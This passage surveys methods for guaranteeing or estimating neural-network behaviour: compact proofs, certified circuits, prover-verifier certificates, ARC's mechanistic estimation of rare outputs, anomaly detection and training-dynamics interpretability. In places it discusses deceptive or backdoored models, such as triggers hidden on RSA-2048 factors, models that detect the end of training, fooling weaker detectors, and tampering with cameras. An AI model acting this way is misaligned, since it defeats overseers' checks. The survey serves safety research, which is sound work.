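The networks that find a maximum have no multilayer perceptron (MLP), a layer of neurons that makes up a large part of an ordinary transformer. Each neuron there typically applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a network that adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. Previous researchers had either left this layer unexplained or run it on every input.

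Yip and colleagues found that each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so that the layer as a whole approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

Here c is a candidate answer and k is one of a few frequencies the network has learned. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum. The error of approximating an area by rectangles has a known bound, which depends on the rectangles' widths and the steepness of the curve. Yip and colleagues used this to compute an informative bound on the layer's error for all inputs, in time proportional to the number of the layer's parameters. They found the same structure in 150 other networks. The bound covers only this layer, and a guarantee for the whole network would need more steps.

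### Distance from a trusted model

Accuracy makes sense only where there is a right answer. If there is none, a developer may still have an older model or a simple rule that people trust. Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose to measure how far a new model f ever departs from such a reference model f₀:

max D(f(x), f₀(x)), taken over all x in C.

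D measures the difference between two outputs, and C, the certification set, should contain every input the model might receive, including very unlikely ones such as a patient with a body temperature of 27°C. For the maze model, f₀ could be a program that always takes the shortest route to the exit, and C could be all mazes up to a certain size. A coin-seeking model would then deviate in any maze where it leaves that route to collect coins. The guarantee depends on f₀ being safe and C being complete. Wei and colleagues treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not necessarily a fault, since the new model may have learned something useful.

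How hard it is to compute the maximum depends on the type of model. A decision tree sorts inputs into a limited number of groups, called leaves, and gives every input in a leaf the same output. If f has 100 leaves and f₀ has 50, finding the maximum takes at most 5,000 comparisons, however many inputs there are. An additive model sums a separate function of each feature, so if f₀ is constant, a computer can find the extremes one feature at a time. With ten features of 100 values each, this takes 1,000 evaluations, compared with 100¹⁰ for a full search.

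For large collections of trees, Wei and colleagues could only bound the maximum. They offer no method designed for neural networks, though general search methods still apply. This guarantee therefore works best for models that people could already read.

### Certificates between a prover and a verifier

Another kind of guarantee draws on interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that does not trust it. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) analyses a classifier built this way. The prover, Merlin, receives a whole image and sends a small piece of it, the certificate, to the verifier, Arthur. Arthur receives only the certificate and decides whether to accept it as evidence that the image belongs to a class, such as "ship".

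Three quantities describe the exchange:

- Completeness is the share of images in the class for which Merlin's certificate convinces Arthur.
- Soundness is the share of images outside the class for which no available certificate would convince him.
- The precision of a certificate is the number of images in the class that contain it, divided by the number of all images that contain it.

If Arthur accepts patches of water as evidence of a ship, completeness is high, but soundness is low because an adversary can fool him with a picture of an empty sea. An auditor can estimate completeness on test images, and soundness by trying to fool Arthur, without examining the inside of either network. The hope is that high scores on both imply high precision, which would mean that the classifier relies on evidence that indicates the class.

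This doesn't follow without a further assumption. Suppose a class has five images, four with a different letter each and a fifth with four digits. Of five images outside the class, one contains all four letters and the others contain one digit each. If Arthur accepts any letter, completeness and soundness are both 80%. But each letter appears in exactly one image inside the class and one outside, so its precision is only 50%. With more letters and digits, completeness and soundness could get arbitrarily close to 100%. Merlin and Arthur can score this well because the letters are spread across several images inside the class but concentrated in one outside it. Wäldchen calls the measure of this pattern the asymmetric feature correlation. The guarantee requires an upper limit on this correlation, and nobody has a good way to estimate one for images and other complex data.

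Wäldchen argues that such tricks are hard to find. He proves that choosing the most misleading certificates is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Under a further conjecture, even finding a good approximation is hard. He cautions that this doesn't rule out deception. The theorem shows that some datasets are hard for every efficient method, but a dishonest company needs to succeed on only one dataset, which may be easy. The result is also a theorem about graphs rather than a test on a trained network, and even a perfect certificate would describe the evidence a classifier uses, not how it processes that evidence.

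### Circuits with a guarantee

Researchers usually test a circuit by switching off the rest of the network and comparing outputs on some sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the samples with whole regions. A circuit C passes if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z,

where f_G is the full network, f_C is the network with everything outside the circuit fixed at constant values, δ is the tolerated difference, and Z contains every image within a small distance of a few chosen ones. To check this, they join the circuit and the full network into one larger network with a shared input, and hand it to a verifier, in this case software that computes guaranteed limits on a network's outputs. Their search starts from the full network and removes components one at a time, as long as the verifier still confirms the match.

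The largest network tested was a small image classifier, whose circuits were subsets of its 72 filters. Each circuit had to match the network throughout a region around three images of the same class. Circuits found by ordinary sampling had about 16 filters on average, and only 46.5% of these circuits matched the network throughout the region. The verified circuits had about 19 filters and all the circuits matched, but finding one took about 50 minutes instead of a quarter of a second. In a small network that processes images from an aircraft taxiing on a runway, fewer than 10% of the sampled circuits matched the network throughout the region being checked.

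Hadad and colleagues also tested a condition in which the discarded components may take any values that inputs in a region could produce. In the 72-filter network, circuits that met this condition contained about 66 filters. The guarantee is valid, but a circuit that leaves out only about six filters hardly explains the network.

Even a small, verified circuit may not be the only one that produces a network's behaviour. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, that always outputs x₂. One of its components computes x₂ directly. Two others compute x₁ and "x₁ or x₂, but not both", and combining these also gives x₂. Both circuits match the network perfectly, but they share no components. Finding one circuit therefore shows that it is enough to produce the behaviour, but does not rule out others.

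### The cost of searching

The smallest circuit would be the easiest to read, but finding it by trying every subset of 72 filters would take 2⁷² checks, or about 5 × 10²¹. Testing the filters for removal one at a time takes only 72 checks, at roughly 40 seconds each in the experiment. The resulting circuit may be larger than necessary, because sometimes two components can be removed together when neither can be removed alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid, and they give conditions under which that holds. Even then, the search may miss a smaller circuit made of different components. They also show that finding the smallest circuit amounts to solving a well-known NP-hard problem, though existing software can often solve moderately sized cases.

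Each check also takes a lot of computation. A ReLU neuron is either on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ patterns of activity, and an exact check may have to consider many of them. Verifiers save time by computing conservative bounds, which may fail to confirm a true property. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, but they expect verifiers to improve.

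### Can a network be unreadable?

Cryptography suggests a more basic limit. Under assumptions that many cryptographers accept but nobody has proved, a program can be rewritten so that its outputs stay the same but no feasible analysis can tell which of several equivalent programs of the same size it came from. This can extend to two programs that differ only on an input nobody can find. For example, a program that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048 could look just like a harmless one, even to someone with the complete code. A large enough neural network can carry out the same computation, so some possible networks have mechanisms that no practical tool could recover from their weights. If the assumptions are right, no efficient method can give a worst-case guarantee for every network.

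The usual reply is that a method can be useful without working on every network, as long as it works on the ones developers train. Gradient descent is unlikely to scramble a mechanism beyond recognition, because doing so doesn't lower the loss. The networks that find a maximum offer modest support, since their attention followed one dominant pattern even though nobody designed them to be readable. The same reply applies to hardness results for circuits, which also concern the worst possible network.

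This reply seems right, but it concerns what ordinary training is likely to produce and proves nothing about a particular network. It also doesn't cover weights that someone has tampered with, or a deceptive model that can influence its own training. A developer who had watched the training might catch some of these cases, because they would have evidence beyond the finished weights.

It also does not solve the problem of accumulating errors, which arose even in ordinary networks that nobody had tried to obscure. Greenspan and colleagues hope to tackle that problem with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to work out which small-scale details fade and which grow as they move to a coarser description. It is not yet known whether trained networks separate into scales cleanly enough for this approach to give bounds. Gross and colleagues suggest estimating the typical effect of the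 unexplained parts instead of assuming the worst case, though the result would no longer be a proof.

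## Can an estimate do the work of a proof?

When a proof isn't feasible, developers usually test a model on random inputs. A model that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. If a model passes all n tests, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After a million tests without a failure, that limit still allows about 3,000 failures in a billion uses.

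Lowering the limit to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests. The result would also hold only if users' inputs came from the same distribution as the tests. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this condition can fail if people choose inputs that cause trouble, as in a jailbreak, or if a deceptive model looks for signs that training is over.

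The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to use mechanistic estimates instead of proofs, calculating from a model's weights how likely the model is to fail, even in ways too rare to show up in any test.

### Calculating instead of sampling

ARC's researchers build their estimates from heuristic arguments, which are numerical approximations that may lack rigorous justification. The most important is the presumption of independence, under which they treat two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

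The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how much sampling an estimate could avoid. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each condition holds on one input in a million, and we can tell from the model's structure that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while waiting for all three to coincide would take about 10¹⁸. But this shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

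The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, gives a working rule for what counts as mechanistic: a method must never rely on unchecked behaviour resembling checked behaviour. The rule applies to single neurons as well as to whole models. The researcher's example is the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. If the scores of 1,000 numbers add up to −30, sampling gives an estimated average of −0.03 over all the numbers. A mechanistic estimate relies instead on the presumption that the unchecked scores are unrelated to these and average zero, which gives −30/2³⁰, or about −0.00000003. If that presumption is right, the true average is probably within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, and the mechanistic estimate is far better.

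The same rule can also give absurd answers. If a function has output 1 on all hundred inputs tried, and nobody has explained why, a mechanistic estimator has to ignore those results when it estimates the outputs for untried inputs. This discards good evidence about an ordinary program, but it makes more sense for a deceptive model, whose good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere.

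### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC conjectures that calculation never has to do worse than sampling, provided that the estimator gets a good enough explanation of the network. According to this Matching Sampling Principle, every architecture M has an estimator G, and every setting θ of the weights has an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, such that for any tolerance ε:

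- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error is no larger than sampling would give with 1/ε² runs.
- It is mechanistic.

As it stands, π could cheat by simply stating the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x, and asks for the average output over x in a randomly chosen context. The second condition becomes

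E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. There are usually far too many contexts for a short explanation to list the answer for each.

The argument for the principle is that anything sampling can detect must have a cause. Suppose a simple calculation estimates that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but the true rate is 49%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. The difference might arise because several parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case the explanation can describe that reuse. Or it might be that only ten bits matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only has to list the ten bits, and the estimator can check all the combinations.

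This is an argument from plausibility. The principle cannot yet be proved, because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. It is also very ambitious. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* that, if the principle holds, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

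Unlike the explanations in most interpretability research, ARC's also don't have to be understandable to people. An explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, as long as an algorithm can use it. The estimator doesn't have to verify it either. A wrong explanation could only weaken the bound in the compact proofs for group-operation networks, but in ARC's scheme it could make the estimate far too low, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. ARC accepts this risk because it hopes to produce explanations by monitoring training, and because verification would multiply the allowed running time by the size of the weights.

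### A worked example

Suppose a network takes two independent inputs, each drawn from a standard normal distribution, and passes each through a ReLU to get h₁ and h₂. How likely is h₁ + h₂ to exceed 1.5?

Each h has a mean of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² ≈ 0.341. If the h's are independent, their means and variances add, so the sum has a mean of 0.798 and a variance of 0.682. If we also treat the sum as Gaussian, the threshold of 1.5 lies 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated chance of exceeding it is about 0.198, compared with the exact value of 0.190.

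The approximation gets much worse further out. It puts the chance that the sum exceeds 4 at about 0.005%, but the true figure is 0.24%, about 45 times higher. The sum has a long tail on the right, while a bell curve is symmetrical. Means and variances don't capture this skew, so a standard correction adds a third statistic that measures it. The correction raises the estimate to 0.064%, which is still too low by a factor of almost four. At 1.5 it gives 0.183, about as far from the truth as the uncorrected estimate.

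Now suppose that the two inputs are always the same number, so that h₁ = h₂. The mean square of the sum is then 4 × 0.5 = 2.0, but an estimator that assumes independence gets 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.399² ≈ 1.32. The chance that the sum exceeds 4 is now 2.3%, more than 400 times the Gaussian estimate. More detailed statistics about h₁ and h₂ separately would not reveal the mistake, so the estimator has to include the fact that they share a source. Here the covariance of the two inputs is enough, but training may create connections that are much harder to describe.

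### Results on random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues extend this calculation to whole networks. They track cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means, variances and covariances. The third- and higher-order cumulants measure how a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. The algorithm, cumulant propagation, starts with the known cumulants of the inputs and updates them layer by layer. Multiplying by the weights changes cumulants in a simple way, so this step adds no error. At each activation function, the algorithm uses a polynomial approximation and drops cumulants above some order K. It ends with an estimate of the output's mean.

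The simplest version fails because it approximates each neuron's variance crudely, and the resulting error doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. Dropping the higher terms does little harm for two different neurons, whose covariance is small in a wide network, but a neuron's variance is its covariance with itself and doesn't shrink with width. Wu and colleagues therefore treat terms that repeat a neuron more carefully. When they removed this and a related adjustment, the error stopped falling with width.

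The researchers tested the algorithm on multilayer perceptrons with random weights, normally distributed inputs and up to 256 neurons per layer. They found the true averages by running about 17 billion samples through the networks. For the same number of arithmetic operations, the best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling did on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller on networks with four. On networks with eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Operation counts also somewhat overstate the method's advantage, because minor operations take up most of the running time in the current code.

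Wu and colleagues also prove that, for networks with a fixed number of layers, each n neurons wide, sampling takes about n times as long as their algorithm to reach the same error, provided the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though the experiments used ReLU. More importantly, the theorem bounds only the average error over random weights, so the error on a particular network could still be large, whereas a compact proof gives a valid bound for every network it is applied to.

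For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold, so that the output became the probability of exceeding 3. When this probability, p, is below 1/N, estimating it from N samples is less accurate than always guessing zero, because sampling has a squared error of about p/N and guessing zero has a squared error of p². *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, a forum post, notes that a guess of zero looks very accurate in absolute terms although it rests on no evidence. Wu and colleagues therefore measured error relative to the true probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, their algorithm had a relative error below 30% for probabilities of around one in 570,000. It still beat the alternatives for probabilities almost 100 times smaller.

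The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had similar success with other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several, including random logic formulas and the permanents of random matrices. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

### Results on trained networks

There is much less evidence for trained networks. Wu and Hilton studied three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on ordinary text and computer code. They drew the input tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as common English words, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token as most likely to come next. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, as measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method could run the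 model only about 65,000 times.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for inputs that make the token more likely, sample mostly from those, and correct for the bias by weighting each sample by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution and q is the new one. The other two extrapolate from the model's activations. The better of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts, a and b, and assumes they are independent. It can then combine the a from any input with the b from any other, which turns 65,000 samples into more than four billion artificial ones. QLD follows ARC's rule only in part, since it starts from sampled activations.

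Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where lower is better. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4 and one ten times too low scores 6.7, so the measure penalizes underestimates more. The table gives average scores over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian fit to the token's score | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
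| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens independent | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens may interact | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling gave the best estimates at every model size. Giving QLD many more samples helped only up to a point, so Wu and Hilton attribute its remaining error to the presumption of independence. They remain interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find at least one input that triggers the event. For a model that computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the hash as random still gives a good estimate of that output's probability. It is also hard to find a triggering input for a model that changes its behavior only when given the factors of RSA-2048.

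The scores in the table make all the methods look somewhat better than they are. Many estimates were exactly zero, which makes the score infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer wouldn't have those probabilities. They compared the methods on the same models without the adjustment, using a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned zero, and QLD's estimates were too high.

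Their own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It generates artificial activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, varies these, and repeats until some produce it. Multiplying the fractions that survive each round gives the estimate. This method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more from token to token. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, it did better than QLD on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes might well prefer a method that overestimates their probability. Parulekar and Liu also warn that some artificial activations may not correspond to any possible text, and they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

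Cumulant propagation has hardly been tried on trained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues used it to train a tiny network to imitate a random one by reducing the estimated difference between them. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees don't extend to partly trained networks. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center reported substantial but unfinished work on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the weights after that layer are trained. Cumulant propagation isn't expected to work even there, because the method drops the high-order cumulants, which training can make the largest.

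### Which event, and on which inputs?

Even a perfect estimator would need a precise description of the event, such as "the model outputs this token". "The model causes a catastrophe" is too vague. ARC suggests building a detector out of other AI models that examine each output, and estimating how often it would raise an alarm. Wu and Hilton similarly suggest defining "writes buggy code" by whether GPT-4 classifies the code as buggy. The detector's mistakes then carry over into the estimate, and a model more capable than the detector may be able to fool it.

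The inputs are also a problem, because nobody can write down the distribution of what users will type. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that it is acceptable to learn about inputs from samples, because training has shaped the weights to look good to people, whereas nothing comparable has shaped the world's data unless someone has tampered with it. To catch a deceptive model, Wu and Hilton propose a distribution broad enough to give at least a small probability to every input that might occur in use. The definition of catastrophe would then have to be strict enough that a harmless model would never meet it by accident.

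Like the bound from a compact proof, an estimate of this kind covers only what the model does, not which mechanisms it contains.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

ARC has hoped to use its explanations to judge single cases as well as averages. If researchers know why a model usually does well, they might be able to notice when it does well on a particular input for a different reason. Noticing this is called mechanistic anomaly detection. For example, the maze model might normally reach the exit by recognising it, but in one maze get there only because coins lie along the route. Its behaviour would look perfect, but the mechanism would be wrong. A more serious case would be an AI system that tampers with the cameras to make the world look good. The detector would flag this because the good pictures would no longer have their usual cause.

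The idea is easy to state in words, but according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Its author says he can't explain how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Work on the idea is mostly on hold.

Part of the difficulty is that ARC's explanations account for an average over many inputs, while an anomaly concerns a single input. In the worked example with identical inputs, the explanation for a mean square of 2.0 is that h₁ always equals h₂, so any case where they differ is an anomaly. In a real network, however, every input activates a slightly different combination of parts. On a maze with red walls, the network may use a colour detector that it used on no earlier maze, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a new reason for reaching the exit.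 Too strict a standard for what counts as the same reason would flag almost every input, while too loose a standard would miss the hacked cameras.

### Bounding what the ignored detail can do

The scale-aware agenda that Greenspan and colleagues proposed in 2026 instead limits how much the unexplained parts of a network can matter. Physicists similarly describe a gas by its temperature and pressure and ignore the individual molecules.

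Renormalisation works in repeated steps. Each step averages over the finest details and adjusts the remaining quantities so that the description still predicts the same large-scale measurements. Quantities that grow with each step are called "relevant", and those that shrink are called "irrelevant". If the irrelevant ones have only a limited effect on the large-scale behaviour, the system has a separation of scales, and a physicist can safely leave them out.

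For a neural network, the guarantee would be that, given the coarse description, changes confined to the irrelevant part can't move a chosen measurement by more than ε. If the many discarded features are independent once the coarse description is fixed, their effects would largely cancel, like errors with random signs. Much of the benefit therefore comes from independence, as in ARC's estimates. Greenspan and colleagues would like a strict bound, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the guarantee they consider realistic is probabilistic, which is weaker than the "worst-case guarantees" in their title might suggest.

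Almost all of this is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues call for a toy model for studying how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting such features from real networks, but they leave the development of both to future work. The results they cite are preliminary work by various researchers, such as a candidate method for identifying features, software that generates artificial data with a known hierarchy, and a theoretical study of how far renormalisation applies to deep networks. Physicists have proved separation of scales for some idealised systems, but nobody yet knows which notion of scale is right for a neural network, or whether there is a single right one.

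Greenspan and colleagues also list ways the approach could fail. The most worrying for safety is what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant quantity, which shrinks at every step but still decisively affects the large-scale behaviour. A mechanism that activates only when given the factors of RSA-2048 could be one, and a method that ranks features by their typical influence would discard it early.

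## What does studying training add to studying the finished model?

Circuit analysis might explain how the maze model's coin detector pushes it towards coins, but not why training produced that mechanism. The coins may always have been at the exit, or a few hundred faulty mazes may have rewarded the model for collecting them. The finished weights could look much the same in both cases, but the developer would have to fix different things.

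Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, show when a mechanism appeared and what came before it. They don't establish its cause, because many things change between checkpoints. To test a possible cause, a researcher can repeat the run with one change, such as moving the coins away from the exits, and see whether coin-seeking still develops. This usually takes several runs, since a new random seed can also change the outcome. A researcher who has the training data can also investigate which examples pushed the weights towards coin-seeking.

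Studying how a mechanism developed can correct a mistaken reading of the finished model. Neurons that respond to only one class of output are easy to interpret, so they once seemed a promising place to start. According to Biderman and colleagues, researchers then found that these neurons harm performance, and a later study explained that they do so because they are left over from early training.

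Biderman and colleagues propose to measure progress in understanding training by what that understanding lets people do. The easiest task is predicting a property of a model before its training ends, and ideally before it begins. Intervening when a run is heading toward an undesirable result is harder, and designing a training procedure that reliably produces a chosen property is hardest. Developers can already predict a model's final loss from its size and computing budget. Biderman and colleagues warn that success at these tasks doesn't prove understanding, since someone could predict a property just by fitting a curve to past runs.

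### Following a circuit through training

The best-known case is the induction head, a component that completes repeated patterns. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly, early in training, just as language models get better at using information from earlier in a text. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* called this perhaps the most prominent progress on understanding training. But Biderman and colleagues later reported that the ability to learn from earlier text can be confined to an early stage of training, and that models rely less on induction heads once they have stored a task in their weights.

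In 2023, Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early on but only much later starts to get unseen ones right. They first worked out that their finished network added numbers modulo 113 by representing them as waves of a few frequencies. They then went back to the training checkpoints and measured how well the network did using only those frequencies, and how well it did without them. The wave mechanism had been growing steadily for a long time before accuracy on unseen sums jumped, which happened as training removed the memorised answers. These "progress measures" revealed gradual change behind an apparently sudden event, but nobody could have computed them before knowing the final mechanism, so they would not have warned of an unfamiliar one.

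In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks in much larger models, the Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Each model comes with 154 checkpoints, and at each checkpoint they searched for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the whole model's performance.

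In most of the models, induction heads appeared soon after about 2 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size. "Name-mover" heads, which copy the correct name in the John-and-Mary task, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. Individual heads changed function as training continued to 300 billion tokens. In the model with 160 million parameters, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which supplied the next item in a sequence, stopped doing so near the end of training, just as a different head started.

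The algorithm hardly changed once the circuit had formed. For the John-and-Mary task, Tigges and colleagues identified three steps in the finished circuit and measured how much each step depended on the expected heads. From then on, the scores stayed generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the final answer. A claim that a particular head copies names may therefore be out of date a few thousand updates later, but it remains true that some heads copy names, using information from heads that mark the repeated one. Someone auditing only the finished model would not learn which findings are durable.

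These components appeared at similar times across model sizes, so a small Pythia model can be used to roughly predict when a larger one will acquire them. But all the models belonged to one family and were trained on the same data, and Tigges and colleagues expect that more complex tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. Later studies cited by Biderman and colleagues support this caution. In one, the layers containing the heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses varied with the random seed, and in others even the high-level mechanism differed between runs.

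A component that appears at the same time as an ability may not be its cause. Biderman and colleagues also describe one of the few direct tests, in which researchers saw that language models suddenly develop an internal structure for syntax and then improve at grammar. The researchers changed when the structure appeared and confirmed that it caused the improvement. This counts as intervening on training, but only for a single ability that they had chosen in advance.

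### Breakthroughs that the loss curve hides

A researcher who looks only for sudden drops in the loss will miss most of what happens during training. If a hundred skills each appear abruptly but at different times, and each lowers the average loss by 1%, the loss curve will look smooth. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find these abrupt changes without choosing in advance which skills to look for.

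They split the loss in two ways. They followed the loss on each example x separately, and they divided each change into contributions from different directions in the space of weights:

L(x; θₜ₊₁) − L(x; θₜ) ≈ Σ_b (b · ∇L(x; θₜ)) (b · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)) + a correction for curvature.

Each b is a direction in which the loss curves sharply at some checkpoint. The first factor is the slope of the loss in that direction, and the second is how far the weights moved. If the weights move 2 units in a direction with slope −0.1 and 1 unit in another with slope +0.05, the loss changes by −0.20 + 0.05 = −0.15. You can't tell from the total alone that movement in the first direction lowered the loss while movement in the second raised it. Kangaslahti and colleagues then grouped the examples whose loss fell at similar times along the same direction.

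They first trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, where they knew which skills to expect. Ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but didn't reveal the skill of carrying a 1. The best group was only 51% carries, compared with 97% when they divided the loss by direction. About 36% of the direction-based groups had their breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary curves.

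They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and kept 26 directions along which the loss fell overall. In 22 of these, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One such group consisted of places where the next word is "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. An automatic procedure produced the groups, but the researchers refined the labels by hand. Their definition of a breakthrough is also lenient, because it is the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a curve that never changes sharply has such a point.

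The method needs very frequent checkpoints and a curvature calculation that takes a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have used it only on small models. It describes a training run that has already happened. A developer might one day use it during training to notice a new skill as it forms, but testing that would need a separate experiment.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers in developmental interpretability look for stages in training without starting from a particular circuit or skill. Their main measure is the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely the weights can change without increasing the loss.

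Take a model with a single weight w and a loss of w². The loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). When ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the first interval becomes 100 times shorter and the second only 10 times. The coefficient is the exponent, so it is 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second, which has a flatter minimum. For many weights, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

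V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is another geometric quantity that equals 1 in simple cases. A lower λ means that more changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected. Nobody can compute this volume for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, instead let the weights wander at random near their current values and measured how much the loss rose on average. The less it rises, the lower the estimate.

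The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics, where probability spreads over all weight settings and shifts as data accumulate. With n examples, most of the probability lies in the region that roughly minimizes nℓ + λ log n, where ℓ is the loss per example and λ is the coefficient. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a λ that is 5 higher. The simpler solution, with the lower λ, has more of the probability until 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about 4,200 examples, and then the probability shifts quickly to the other. Gradient descent is a different process, and Hoogland and colleagues treat the connection as an analogy. They also estimate λ throughout training, although it is defined only at a minimum of the loss.

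They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training into five stages, with a boundary wherever the estimate briefly stopped changing. In the first stage, the model learned to predict a word from the one before it, and in the second it learned common short phrases. It formed heads that attend to the previous word in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when it also became better at using earlier text. Similar divisions appeared with other random seeds.

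Most of the stages in this model and a second, smaller one matched a recognisable change in structure or behaviour. This is encouraging, but the researchers drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes that fitted them. They had many measurements to choose from, and some would probably change in any long stretch of training. They also needed to know about induction heads beforehand to recognise the stage in which these formed. By the test of Biderman and colleagues, this is still description, because the researchers drew the boundaries from a completed curve and didn't forecast what the model would learn next.

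### Comparing features between checkpoints

To follow a feature, a researcher needs to find it in two different sets of weights. Persona vectors, introduced by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in 2025, offer a fairly simple way to do this for character traits. A researcher prompts a model to show a trait, such as agreeing with users whatever they say, and then to show the opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases, v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes, which researchers call steering, should make the trait stronger.

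In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted such vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. They may have existed earlier, because the method works only once a model can write coherently. Traits developed at different rates. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end of pretraining.

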